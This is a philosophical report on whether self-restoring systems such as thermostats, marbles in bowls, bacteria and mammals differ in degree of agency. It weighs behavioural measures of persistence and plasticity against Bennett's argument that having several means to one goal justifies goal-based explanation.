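# Degrees of agency in self-restoring systems, and whether having several means to a goal raises them

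## Self-restoring systems, and what it would mean to call one more of an agent

A self-restoring system tends to return to a certain state, or range of states, after something pushes it away. Examples include a room with a thermostat, a marble in a bowl, a steam engine with a governor and a warm-blooded animal. Few people would call all of these agents, and fewer would call them agents to the same degree, but it is not obvious what makes one more of an agent than another. One common suggestion is that a system is more of an agent if it can return by several means. This is hard to assess because "agent", "more" and "several means" can each mean more than one thing.

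### The thermostat and the marble

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes an ordinary thermostat as a switch that closes when it cools to 66 degrees and opens when it warms to 70. Suppose the room is at 68 on a cold evening and the furnace is off. The house loses heat, and the temperature falls. At 66 the switch closes, a gas valve opens and the furnace lights. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the room warms to 70, where the switch opens and the furnace goes out. Then the room cools and the cycle repeats. A well-insulated house cools much more slowly than its furnace warms it, as the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* notes, so the furnace is off for most of each cycle.

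The heat loss is a disturbance, meaning any change inside or outside the system that pushes it away from the state it returns to. An open door or a rising wind makes the disturbance larger. The set point is the reference value that the system compares its measurement with. People would say this thermostat's set point is 68, though the switch responds only to 66 and 70. The arrangement is an example of negative feedback, in which a measured departure from a reference value causes a change that reduces the departure. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, divides such a loop into four parts: the variable under control (here, the room temperature), a sensor that monitors it (a thermometer), a comparator that checks the reading against the desired value (the thermostat), and an effector that corrects the error (the furnace).

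A feedback loop restores the value it measures, which may not be the value people care about. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against the other side of the wall that held his thermostat. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and his study gets cold.

A cruise-control example in the same chapter gives a figure for the effect of feedback. Suppose that each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to a car's speed and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5. A controller without feedback sets the throttle from the desired speed alone. For 65 mph it holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees, and on a 1% hill the car slows to 60. Now let the controller read the speedometer and open the throttle by ten times the shortfall. Write *r* for the desired speed, *y* for the actual speed, *u* for the throttle angle and *w* for the grade in per cent. Then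 *y* = 10*u* − 5*w* and *u* = 10(*r* − *y*), which together give

*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101.

The same hill now slows the car by 5/101 of a mile per hour, about 0.05 mph instead of 5. But even on level road the car runs about 0.6 mph below the set speed, because the throttle opens only in response to a shortfall and so stays open only while some shortfall remains.

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to the bottom, after overshooting a few times. But it has no sensor, and no reference value to compare a reading with. Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl bring it back. In *Goal-directedness*, an entry in the Principia Cybernetica Web encyclopedia, Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish a stable system, which returns to equilibrium without effort, from a goal-directed one, which must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. The thermostat fits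 the second description. If it is 50 degrees outside and someone disconnects the furnace, the room drifts towards 50 and stays there. Still, the contrast is harder to draw from behaviour alone, and Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses the marble as a counterexample to attempts to do so.

Living bodies keep their temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within limits, and the physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word homeostasis for this in 1926. Billman defines it as a self-regulating process by which biological systems stay stable while adjusting to changing external conditions. Cannon chose the Greek word for "similar" over the word for "same" because the regulated values vary. Kuang and Naik (2026), in *How should we teach homeostasis*, point out that the term has been ambiguous from the start, since Cannon used it for both the stable condition and the processes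 that sustain it. The processes matter more for questions about agency, because a stable condition does not do anything. Kuang and Naik also stress that body temperature fluctuates around a set point and that keeping it there takes a continuous supply of energy. It is unclear whether a body literally contains a set point, as a thermostat contains a dial setting. *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* lists the existence of set points among the questions that have puzzled physiologists for decades.

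### Function, goal-directedness, agency and mind

Discussions of these systems often run four notions together.

A thing's function is what it is for. A marble rolling around in a bowl need not have a function. But Bedau imagines people who put such a bowl on a surface to test whether the surface is stable, and for them the marble has a function, although it rolls exactly as before. So a system can gain a function without any change in how it works. It can also keep its function after it stops working, as a thermostat with a corroded switch is still for keeping the room warm.

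The corroded thermostat has lost its goal-directedness, the property of behaving in ways that tend to bring about a certain end state. The system need not have any idea of that end state. *Concepts of Agency in Biology (Okasha 2023)*, an online summary of a paper by the philosopher Samir Okasha, describes a thin notion of an "intelligent agent" whose behaviour is goal-directed without any mental representation of the goal. Thermostats are among its examples.

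The disagreement starts with whether goal-directedness is enough for agency. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They build on an older four-part definition, which requires that a system have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal or norm, and adjust what it does in light of it. *Biological agency*, a paper sceptical of the concept's value to biology, takes agency to mean goal-directed, self-determining activity, which every organism shows with or without a nervous system. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) is about a more demanding kind of agency, the capacity to model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the best. A thermostat lacks that capacity, and according to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides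 a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), most people would not want to call it a true agent, because it merely reacts.

Mind is a further notion, involving beliefs and desires, and perhaps experience. Someone could consistently hold that a bacterium is an agent but has none of these. Bennett, the main source for the idea that having several means makes a difference, asks when we may explain a system's behaviour by its thoughts and wants. That is a question about mind, so applying his answer to agency is an extra step.

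### What a claim of degree could mean

Someone who calls a mammal more of an agent than a thermostat might be comparing them by a single quantity, such as the factor by which a system reduces a disturbance. For the cruise control, that factor is 101. With a single quantity, we can rank any two systems that have a value for it and say how much they differ.

Agency might instead consist of several quantities. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes three ordered scales. A system's way of generating actions can be reactive, stateful (dependent on a stored estimate of the situation) or epistemic. Its model of outcomes can cover mere associations, the effects of interventions, or counterfactuals. Its adaptation can be contextual, parametric or reflective. The thermostat is reactive and has no outcome model of its own, since the designers' knowledge of heating is implicit in how they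 built it. On a scheme like this, one system clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. A controller that plans a day ahead but never learns therefore can't be ranked against one that learns but responds only to the current reading, unless someone can justify a way of weighing planning against learning.

The remaining possibility is a threshold with degrees above it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum for agenthood and then classifies whatever meets it. The thermostat fails the minimum because it keeps a set point but only compares the current temperature against it. If the thermostat lies below a threshold, adding a second heater gives it another means to its goal but need not make it more of an agent, whereas on a plain scale the second heater could count for a little.

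The number of means a system has also depends on where we draw its boundary. Abel and colleagues observe that a thermostat's boundary can be drawn in several ways. The box on the wall has only one output, a switch, no matter how many heaters it controls, but if the system includes the heaters, each one counts as a means. In the cases below, the system consists of the controller and the devices it drives, and the room is its surroundings.

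### Four senses of "flexible means"

Here, a means is a kind of process or movement by which a system brings about its end state. People who say that a system has flexible means can be talking about any of four things. This four-way division is the report's own, although parts of it have precedents.

They may only mean that the system reaches the same state by different paths, which philosophers call plasticity. The marble does this, reaching the bottom of the bowl from the left or the right, fast or slowly, but always by rolling.

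People who call one self-restoring system more of an agent than another may mean that it has a backup, a second process that also restores the end state. Nothing chooses this process by considering its likely benefits or drawbacks. Billman describes this kind of redundancy in the body, where feedback systems overlap so that the failure of one component need not be catastrophic. A household example is an emergency heater that turns on at 62 degrees.

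A selected means is one of several available processes, used because it suits the circumstances better than the others. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* gives an example from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a robot taxi they call "utility-based", which scores possible routes by time, cost and comfort and takes the one with the best trade-off. The line between spare and selected means is not perfectly sharp. If a designer writes a fixed rule, such as "heat pump above 40 degrees outside, furnace below", the device in use does suit the weather, but the designer made the comparison beforehand.

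Finally, an acquired means is a process that the system did not have at first and came to use because it worked. This is narrower than learning in general. The feedback-control textbook mentions thermostats with motion detectors that learn from the household's comings and goings what the temperature should be at each hour. Such a thermostat learns a set point but acquires no new means of reaching it, since it still has only the furnace.

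### The test cases

Seven systems will serve as test cases throughout.

- A marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push.
- An on-off thermostat, with one furnace and a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70.
- A thermostat with a back-up heater. If the furnace fails and the room falls to 62 degrees, a separate switch turns on an electric heater. Nothing in the system compares the two devices.
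- A house controller that can run a heater, move the blinds and open the windows. It estimates what each would do to the temperature and what it would cost, and uses the cheapest that will do. On a sunny winter morning it raises the blinds, and on a dark one it lights the heater.
- A controller that learns which device warms the room. It starts with several outputs and no information about their effects, tries them, and keeps using those after which the temperature rose.
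- A bacterium, such as *Escherichia coli*, which swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards the food, and does so again if a current carries it off.
- A mammal keeping warm. It shivers, raises its fur and narrows the blood vessels in its skin, and it also moves into the sun or out of the wind. Humans add clothing and closed windows to the list.

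Proposals for ranking self-restoring systems by agency use different criteria. One ranks a system higher the better it holds its end state against disturbance. The argument that having several means to a goal raises agency draws on Bennett's unity condition, which requires a goal-based explanation to cover a class of behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares how simply a system can be described as pursuing a goal with how simply it can be described as a device. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), the test is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), tie the degree of agency to the number and depth of hierarchical structures inside the system. Others consider whose goal the system pursues. Heylighen and Joslyn say that natural selection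 built the goal of survival into organisms, while a thermostat gets its primary goals from its designers. Abel and colleagues hold that every such measurement is relative to a frame of reference, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

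## Agency as holding an end state against disturbance

One way to rank self-restoring systems is by their behavior alone. On this view, a system ranks higher the more disturbances it can recover from and the more directly it recovers. The scientists and philosophers who developed this view from the 1940s on mostly asked whether a system is goal-directed at all, but their definitions include ranges and distances that could be used to build a scale.

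### Purpose without minds or future causes

In the early 1940s purpose was a discredited idea in science, chiefly because it seemed to need causes that come after their effects. If a torpedo turns left because it will then hit a ship, a later event seems to explain an earlier one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) kept the idea of purpose without the backward causation. A target-seeking torpedo turns because signals from the ship are reaching it now, and the turn reduces the error in its course. This explanation doesn't require future causes or assume that the torpedo has a mind. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

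Rosenblueth and colleagues study how an object's output relates to its input, leaving aside its internal structure. Output is any change the object makes in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. Some purposeful behaviour uses no feedback once it has started. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, whereas a target-seeking torpedo keeps correcting its course.

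They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argue that purpose is sometimes a plain fact of physiology. A person who lifts a glass of water selects the goal, and the muscle contractions follow without her choosing them. The label also excludes a good deal. A clock, for example, runs in an orderly way, but its movement leads to no final condition.

This scheme excludes a marble in a bowl early, because the marble supplies none of the energy for its motion. A thermostat with its furnace is active, purposeful and under feedback control, but it does not predict anything. The scheme then grades behavior by its order of prediction. An amoeba follows a source without predicting where the source will go. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target.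 Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction, while humans can reach quite high ones.

They also point out that feedback can make things worse. If a machine overshoots its target, corrects and overshoots by more, it swings more and more widely and misses. In much the same way, patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water as they bring it to their mouths. So a system with a feedback loop does not necessarily hold its end state.

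In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define the fit between a response and its circumstances, which he called directive correlation. Suppose a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship, and the ship changes course. The turn changes both where the ship will be and, through the sound, where the torpedo steers. The two changes match, so the torpedo still hits, and they would also have matched if the ship had turned some other way. A response and its circumstances are directively correlated, relative to an outcome, when an earlier event affects both and they would still combine to produce the outcome over a range of variations in that event. The correlation is tighter when this range is wider.

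In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite defined goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity, the capacity to reach the goal under a variety of circumstances. He called the set of circumstances under which the behaviour succeeds its "variancy". Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, works from a 1947 version of the same concept.

Ernest Nagel, who developed the view furthest, held that goal-directedness comes from the way a system's parts are organised, so that a change in some parts leads others to change in a way that corrects for it. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains that this account doesn't depend on a system's history or its designer's intentions. A system that came together by accident could still be goal-directed, and a designed system may not do what its designer intended, as when a weapon homes in on innocent people. Anyone can test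 whether a system is goal-directed by disturbing it and watching how it responds. At its strongest, the behavioural view covers falcons, missiles and kidneys with one account, and it explains their goals without assuming goals anywhere else.

### Persistence and plasticity, with the blood as an example

Tugby defines the two core properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if it responds to any internal or external disturbance within a certain range with changes that keep it on course for that outcome.

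Nagel's example is the water in mammalian blood, which Bedau retells in a form simpler than the real physiology. The blood stays at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the water concentration rises above 90%, and the two rates change so that more water leaves than enters. When the animal sweats, the concentration falls and the rates change the other way. The system is persistent because it compensates for drinking and sweating. It is plastic because it returns to 90% from above and from below, and can do so with different contributions from the kidneys and muscles.

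Persistence and plasticity both come in degrees. An animal that can recover from severe dehydration has persistence over a wider range than one that can recover only from mild dehydration. Two animals may also tolerate the same water loss, but one may get back to 90% sooner. A system has more plasticity if it can reach its end state from more starting states, or by more paths.

Because of the "or" in the definition of plasticity, a system can be plastic without having several means to its goal. The marble counts as very plastic, although its only means is rolling. In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell described something more specific, listing "the use of alternative means towards the same end" among the marks of directed behaviour.

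### Measurements on bacteria and a person

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, quantified both properties in *Escherichia coli* swimming up a chemical gradient and in a human subject searching for a source of heat.

For persistence they count moves. Let *N* be the number of moves in some region, *G* the number that bring the mover closer to the goal, and *R* the probability that a random mover would get closer by chance, given the layout of the space. Then

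*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

A random mover scores 0 on average, and one that always moves closer to the goal scores 1. *R* is one half on an open line. On a grid it can be lower, because only one of the four permitted moves may lead closer to the goal, or higher near an edge that blocks moves away from the goal.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a line of slope *S*, and define plasticity as *Q* = 1/*S*. If every path is straight, path length equals starting distance, so *S* and *Q* are both 1. If each extra unit of starting distance adds two units to the path, *Q* is 0.5. Older definitions require only that a system reach the goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea replaced this criterion because even a random walker eventually reaches the goal in the one- and two-dimensional spaces they consider.

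The bacteria swam in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of an attractant that they cannot digest. Lee and McShea used existing recordings, discarded tracks shorter than two seconds and noted each bacterium's position every half second. They divided the channel into eleven bands, with positions running from 0 at the most concentrated end to 1,022 at the weakest. In the band from 500 to 600, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of about 0.045. Persistence was similar almost everywhere else, but it was slightly negative at the concentrated end and reached 0.157 at the weakest. Lee and McShea attributed both exceptions to the way tracks break off near the edges of the camera's view.

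The channel had no natural finishing line, so the calculation used an arbitrary one at 300. Paths to it had a slope of 1.401, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. A second calculation, with the line at 100, gave a slope of 1.994 and a plasticity of 0.502.

The human subject moved one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate with a heat source hidden underneath. Each of the 40 runs started from the centre, with the source in a new place. On average, the subject first felt the warmth about 3.9 grid units from the source, or roughly 10 centimetres. Persistence ranged from 0.39 to 0.48 within four units of the source and from 0.09 to 0.26 between four and twelve units. It probably stayed above zero in the farther range because the subject could see the edges of the plate and avoided them. The values beyond twelve units are unusable because they rest on too little data, with the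 highest, 1, based on only two moves.

| | *E. coli* | Human subject |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.03 to 0.05 over most of the channel | 0.09 to 0.48, up to 12 units from the source |
| Slope of path length against distance | 1.401 (line at 300), 1.994 (line at 100) | 5.673 |
| Plasticity | 0.714 and 0.502 | 0.176 |

The human's slope of 5.673 is slightly inflated because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line and path length in steps along the grid. Even a perfect route to a diagonal target would be about 1.4 times the straight-line distance, but this accounts for only a small part of the slope.

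Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is continuous and that it has at least two partly independent components, persistence and plasticity. Their thought experiment supports the second conclusion well. In it, one person always heads for the goal but in fine zigzags, so nearly every move brings her slightly closer, but her path is very long. She has high persistence and low plasticity. Another person mostly makes small random movements but occasionally covers a lot of ground in a straight line to the goal, which gives him low persistence and high plasticity.

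The data support it less well. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity and the human had the reverse, but Lee and McShea warn against comparing values from set-ups this different. A better hint comes from the bacteria alone. Persistence was about 0.03 in the band next to each finishing line, yet plasticity was 0.714 for one line and 0.502 for the other. But these are only two values, and they include only tracks that reached a line. Bacteria that wandered were less likely to reach a line while the camera was following them, so the typical path may have looked straighter than it was. Lee and McShea saw no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope.

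These measures could rank two species of migrating bird, or successive floor-sweeping robots, if they faced the same task. But Lee and McShea set no minimum score for goal-directedness, and they apply the measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They need that restriction because a marble released on the side of a bowl full of honey would score higher than the bacteria and the human on both measures. The marble slides to the bottom without overshooting, so every move brings it closer and its persistence is 1. Its path is as short as the bowl allows, so its plasticity is also 1.

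### The equilibrium problem

The honey makes the problem easier to see, but the problem arises without it. An ordinary marble in a bowl, or a damped pendulum pushed by gusts of wind, returns to the same state from many positions and after many disturbances. Bedau calls the difficulty of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

Nagel accepted that persistence and plasticity are present in almost any process that restores an equilibrium, and he thought a concept covering nearly everything would be superfluous. Bedau adds that, by these criteria, a broken system would have the wrong goal. If a fault makes a thermostat hold the room steadily at 50 degrees, its behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to 50, but people would say it is failing to reach 68.

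Bedau rejects distinguishing the thermostat from the marble on the grounds that people care about room temperature and not about marbles. Undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody has taken an interest in, and a marble does not gain a goal when someone cares very much whether it returns to the bottom of a bowl.

Nagel's own remedy was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others at that moment. The rough idea is that marbles and pendulums are too simple to qualify. But it isn't clear which variables have to be independent of which, and Bedau works through the possible readings.

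**S1** requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, which excludes an idealised pendulum. But a pendulum satisfies S1 if its bob hangs from a rubber band that lengthens and shortens with the local temperature, because temperature and gravity are independent variables and both affect the motion. A pendulum hung from a balloon also satisfies it, because the pull of gravity on the bob varies slightly as air pressure moves the balloon up and down. Neither pendulum seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Most real pendulums satisfy S1 as well, because air resistance and small changes in length affect their motion.

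**S2 requires at least two independent restoring forces to govern the system.** The rubber band and the balloon change how the pendulum swings, but only gravity brings it back, so S2 excludes both cases. The blood-water system passes because the kidneys and the muscles each help restore the concentration. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. It meets S2 because gravity and magnetism are independent and both pull the bob back to its resting point, but Bedau argues that adding a magnet won't make a pendulum goal-directed.

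S3 requires the restoring variables to be independent but coordinated. It excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism do not work together in any interesting way. But it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood's water concentration and not directly to each other. Bedau thinks S3 is too broad as well, since some complex equilibrium systems satisfy it.

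**S4 requires the deflecting variables to be independent of the restoring variables.** It excludes all these pendulums because their restoring forces balance the disturbing ones, so the two are not independent. It wrongly excludes the blood for the same reason. A persistent system is one whose restoring changes match its disturbances, so S4 excludes most of the systems it should include.

**S5: the deflecting and restoring variables must be independent, apart from whatever balance the system itself brings about.** Nagel retreated to this version after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. He supported it with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and spread as it speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The laws of nature alone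 don't tie the two together, so the balance must come from how the machine is built. Bedau replies that the marble and bowl also satisfy S5. If the bowl is shattered, it has no sides to balance a push on the marble, so that balance also depended on how the system was built.

Bedau also considers a proposal that the causal link between disturbance and restoration must not be "simple and direct". His counterexample is a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from the bob of another pendulum, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The rubber band's length varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal links are very indirect, but the device is still just a pendulum.

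### Why the magnet matters

Of these devices, the magnetic pendulum bears most directly on whether having several means makes a system more of an agent. It has one end state and two processes that can each restore it alone. Nothing chooses between them, so the magnet is a spare means. If agency depended on the number of means, the magnetic pendulum should be more of an agent than the ordinary one.

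The behavioural criterion ranks agents by how well they hold an end state, so it places a magnetic pendulum above an ordinary one. A strong magnet holds the bob more firmly in a wind and brings it back faster. A back-up heater likewise makes a thermostat more persistent, since it keeps the room warm through an internal disturbance, the failure of the furnace. Bedau, however, calls the magnetic pendulum no more genuinely goal-directed than other pendulums.

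The blood-water system has two restoring processes, the kidneys and the muscles, and the pendulum also has two, gravity and the magnet. On Bedau's account, neither pair is coordinated. Yet most people would call the blood-water system goal-directed and the pendulum not, so neither the number of restoring processes nor the coordination between them explains the difference.

This doesn't rule out that having multiple means raises agency. Bedau asks whether a second force can give a goal to something that has none. A second means might add nothing to a pendulum but still add something to a system that already has a goal, although a general worry is that redundancy only makes a system more reliable. Also, nothing selects the magnet, whereas the house controller picks its device to suit the weather.

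### Two replies

A defender of the behavioural view can accept every equilibrium system as an agent of a very low degree. Nagel complained that a concept that applies to nearly everything distinguishes nothing. That complaint has less force against a scale, which can still separate things by degree, as temperature does even though everything has one. Bedau would object that a real goal differs in kind from the mere appearance of one, so no amount of added complexity could turn the appearance into a real goal. But someone who thinks agency is entirely a matter of degree denies that there is any such difference in kind.

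The harder problem for this reply is that the scale has to put the marble near the bottom, but persistence and plasticity, as Lee and McShea compute them, put the marble in honey at the top. A defender might count the kinds of disturbance a system can handle instead of measuring how straight its path is. The marble recovers from pushes but not from a tilted bowl, whereas a mammal stays warm through wind, rain, exercise and the loss of some of its fur. This ranks the extremes more sensibly, but it requires a way to count kinds of disturbance. With a coarse enough list, the thermostat does no better than the marble, because each resists changes in only one quantity.

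The other reply is to require a mechanism that the system itself supplies. Rosenblueth and colleagues already required an internal source of energy and signals that correct the error. In 1974, Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished processes governed only by natural laws, like the ball in the bowl, from processes that run on an internal program. Lee and McShea say that such accounts largely avoid including too many systems. Bedau disagrees, and says in a note that analogous conclusions apply to these accounts.

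The mechanism reply seems stronger than he allows, because S5 requires less than a mechanism. It requires only that the balance depend on how the system is built, which is true of a bowl. When a governor is disconnected, its arms still spread and the engine still speeds up and slows down, but the link between them is gone. A shattered bowl has no restoring process left to link to anything. The thermostat is like the governor, because its sensor can give the wrong reading for the room, as when ovens behind the wall warm the thermostat and leave the study cold. A marble in a bowl can't go wrong in this way, because the slope pushes it back without responding to any reading.

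Requiring a separate sensor, however, makes whether a system has a goal depend partly on its internal structure, which the behavioural view was meant to leave aside. An investigator can detect some of this structure from outside by warming the sensor alone and seeing whether the furnace goes off, but watching the room temperature isn't enough. Under this requirement, a thermostat that keeps an empty box at 68 degrees on an uninhabited planet would also have a goal. Bedau would disagree, because he thinks a goal-directed system's behaviour must be of value to something.

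### Goals that are never reached

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different objection to the behavioural view. In his example, a cat crouches at a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. Because the cat never reaches its goal, we can't infer the goal from successful behaviour, and its posture fits several goals equally well. Negative feedback doesn't help much either, because people have searched for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and these can't send back signals to correct the search.

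Tugby describes problems with the natural repair, which is to ask what the system would have done. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and cream isn't the goal of its crouching. And if the owner would offer salmon whenever a mouse appeared, making the cat forget the mouse, then it is false that the cat would have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Adding "unless something gets in the way" makes the test trivial if an obstacle is anything that would prevent success, and impossible to write down if every obstacle must be listed. Tugby suspects that goal-directedness is a real property that explains such facts about what a system would do, and that nobody will succeed in reducing it to those facts.

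The repair works better for simple self-restoring systems. On a very cold night, a furnace that is too small may run constantly and hold the room at only 60 degrees. If the end state were wherever the system settles, it would be 60. But on a milder night, the same furnace would heat the room to 70, shut off, and start again when the room cooled to 66, which shows that the thermostat is there to keep the room between 66 and 70.

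## The argument from several means to one goal

A marble rolls back to the bottom of its bowl from any side, but a small wall in its path stops it. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), treated the response to an obstacle as the test of whether a mind is at work. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall stands between them, he soon climbs it or finds a way round.

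James's other comparison is between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under the base of a water-filled jar inverted over the pail, although a short detour down to the rim would free them. A frog that needs air also swims straight up, but when it meets the base of the jar, it explores until it finds the way down and out. Romeo and the frog have a fixed end and can change their path indefinitely, whereas the filings and the bubbles follow a fixed path, and whether they reach the end depends on accident.

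James concluded that the mark of mentality is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". He meant that the idea of the end helps determine what the agent does, so the agent must select its means, and merely having spare ones is not enough.

But choice is hard to observe. A headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. James reports that the nineteenth-century writers Pflüger and Lewes argued that a machine would not do this, since pulling the trigger for a shotgun's right barrel never fires the left barrel just because the right one is empty. James left open whether they were right. He also noted that a frog with only its spinal cord makes such movements almost as regularly as a jumping-jack. And an outside observer could not tell reflexes from voluntary acts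 by how well they suit a purpose, because shutting the eye against a cinder suits its purpose as well as running for a train does.

Bennett's argument does not require anyone to observe a choice. It depends on how many mechanisms produce the behaviour.

### Why explain anything by a goal?

Suppose that chemistry can explain every movement an animal makes. Chemical explanations use deeper, more general and more precise principles than explanations by thoughts and wants, so why mention thoughts and wants at all? Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers four answers. The first is that chemistry cannot explain some movements, which he says nobody believes today. The second is that we often don't know the chemistry, but this would make thoughts and wants a stopgap. The third is that the choice needs no justification, a view he finds in some of what the philosopher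 Daniel Dennett writes about thermostats. The fourth, Bennett's own, is that an explanation by a goal groups together behaviours that a chemical explanation would not.

His argument has four steps.

1. We can sometimes explain the same class of behaviour either by a goal or by a mechanism, and the two explanations then compete.
2. If a single mechanistic generalisation covers the whole class, the mechanistic explanation prevails.
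3. If many mechanisms produce the behaviour, and all they have in common is their tendency to bring about the goal, then no single mechanistic generalisation covers the class. The goal-based explanation reports a pattern that nothing else reports.
4. So we are entitled to explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only in cases of the kind that step 3 describes.

Step 4 is the unity condition. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, justifies step 2 on the grounds that mechanistic explanation is more basic and uses more widely applicable concepts. He adds that it might still be preferable even if it took two or three mechanistic generalisations to match one goal-based one. Step 3 is compatible with mechanistic explanations of single episodes. When an animal chases down a rabbit, its muscles and nerves explain that chase more deeply than its hunger does. But they don't explain what the chase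 has in common with yesterday's digging and last week's ambush. Someone who knows that the animal wants food can also predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow", without knowing how.

The thermostat fails at step 2 because the rule for when its switch opens and closes covers everything it does, and this rule doesn't include 68 degrees as a goal. Although the thermostat behaves as if it "wanted" the room to be warmer and "thought" that closing the switch would warm it, Bennett concludes that this account is false. He still finds it worth studying because it has the right form. A similar account of a vending machine doesn't even have the right form. The philosopher Ned Block had described one as having something like a desire for a nickel, but Bennett objects that the machine never does anything in order to get a nickel.

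### Kinds of input and kinds of movement

Step 3 requires a way to tell when several pieces of behaviour share a mechanism. For Bennett, a single mechanism takes an animal from one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output. A sensory kind depends on the intrinsic nature of the input, such as a particular smell or a dark patch in the visual field. A motor kind depends on how the muscles move. Suppose that whenever a sea animal detects a trace of a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. This generalisation links a sensory kind to a motor kind, so we would explain nothing more by saying that the animal wants food.

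An evidential kind, by contrast, consists of inputs that are all evidence for the same thing, such as that the animal could get food by doing something. The smell of a rabbit, a rustle in the grass and a fresh burrow may have nothing else in common. An instrumental kind consists of movements that are all likely to have the same result. Chasing and digging use the muscles differently, but both can get the animal food. If we can describe a class of behaviour only as "the animal has evidence that some movement will get it food, and it makes that movement", we can't describe it without mentioning food. This is why Bennett thinks we may mention food in saying what the animal wants.

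A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue shows how the two descriptions compete. The chameleon plausibly wants the fly and thinks that flicking out its tongue will get it. Suppose physiologists then find a fairly simple causal link in which a nearby fly triggers the tongue and the fly's position sets the tongue's direction. The tongue moves differently each time, but a few adjustable quantities account for all the differences, so Bennett counts one mechanism. He expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" and to stop talking about what the chameleon wanted.

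Whether inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on how they affect the animal, not on how they look to us. For example, an animal might respond whenever another animal nearby is frightened. An observer might see only varied signs of fear, while the responding animal detects the same smell every time.

### One mechanism, a few, thousands

Bennett says that the unity condition is a matter of degree. He thinks we should not speak of thoughts and wants where one mechanism covers the behaviour, but should where thousands of mechanisms serve the same goal. In many cases in between, he considers such talk "permissible but not very good". He gives no formula, so we can't infer how much better such talk is with two thousand mechanisms than with one thousand.

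This ranks the test cases differently from persistence and plasticity. The marble and the ordinary thermostat rank lowest, since one mechanistic generalisation covers each. The bacterium as described so far ranks with them, because one rule about when to tumble covers all its movement towards food. James's headless frog is harder to place. It wipes acid off its breast with both forepaws and off the outside of its elbow with the hind foot on the same side, and it can use the opposite foot if that one is missing. These movements could come from several mechanisms, or from just two, one that adjusts to the position of the acid and another that takes over after an injury. An animal that runs, climbs, swims and digs for its food ranks far higher.

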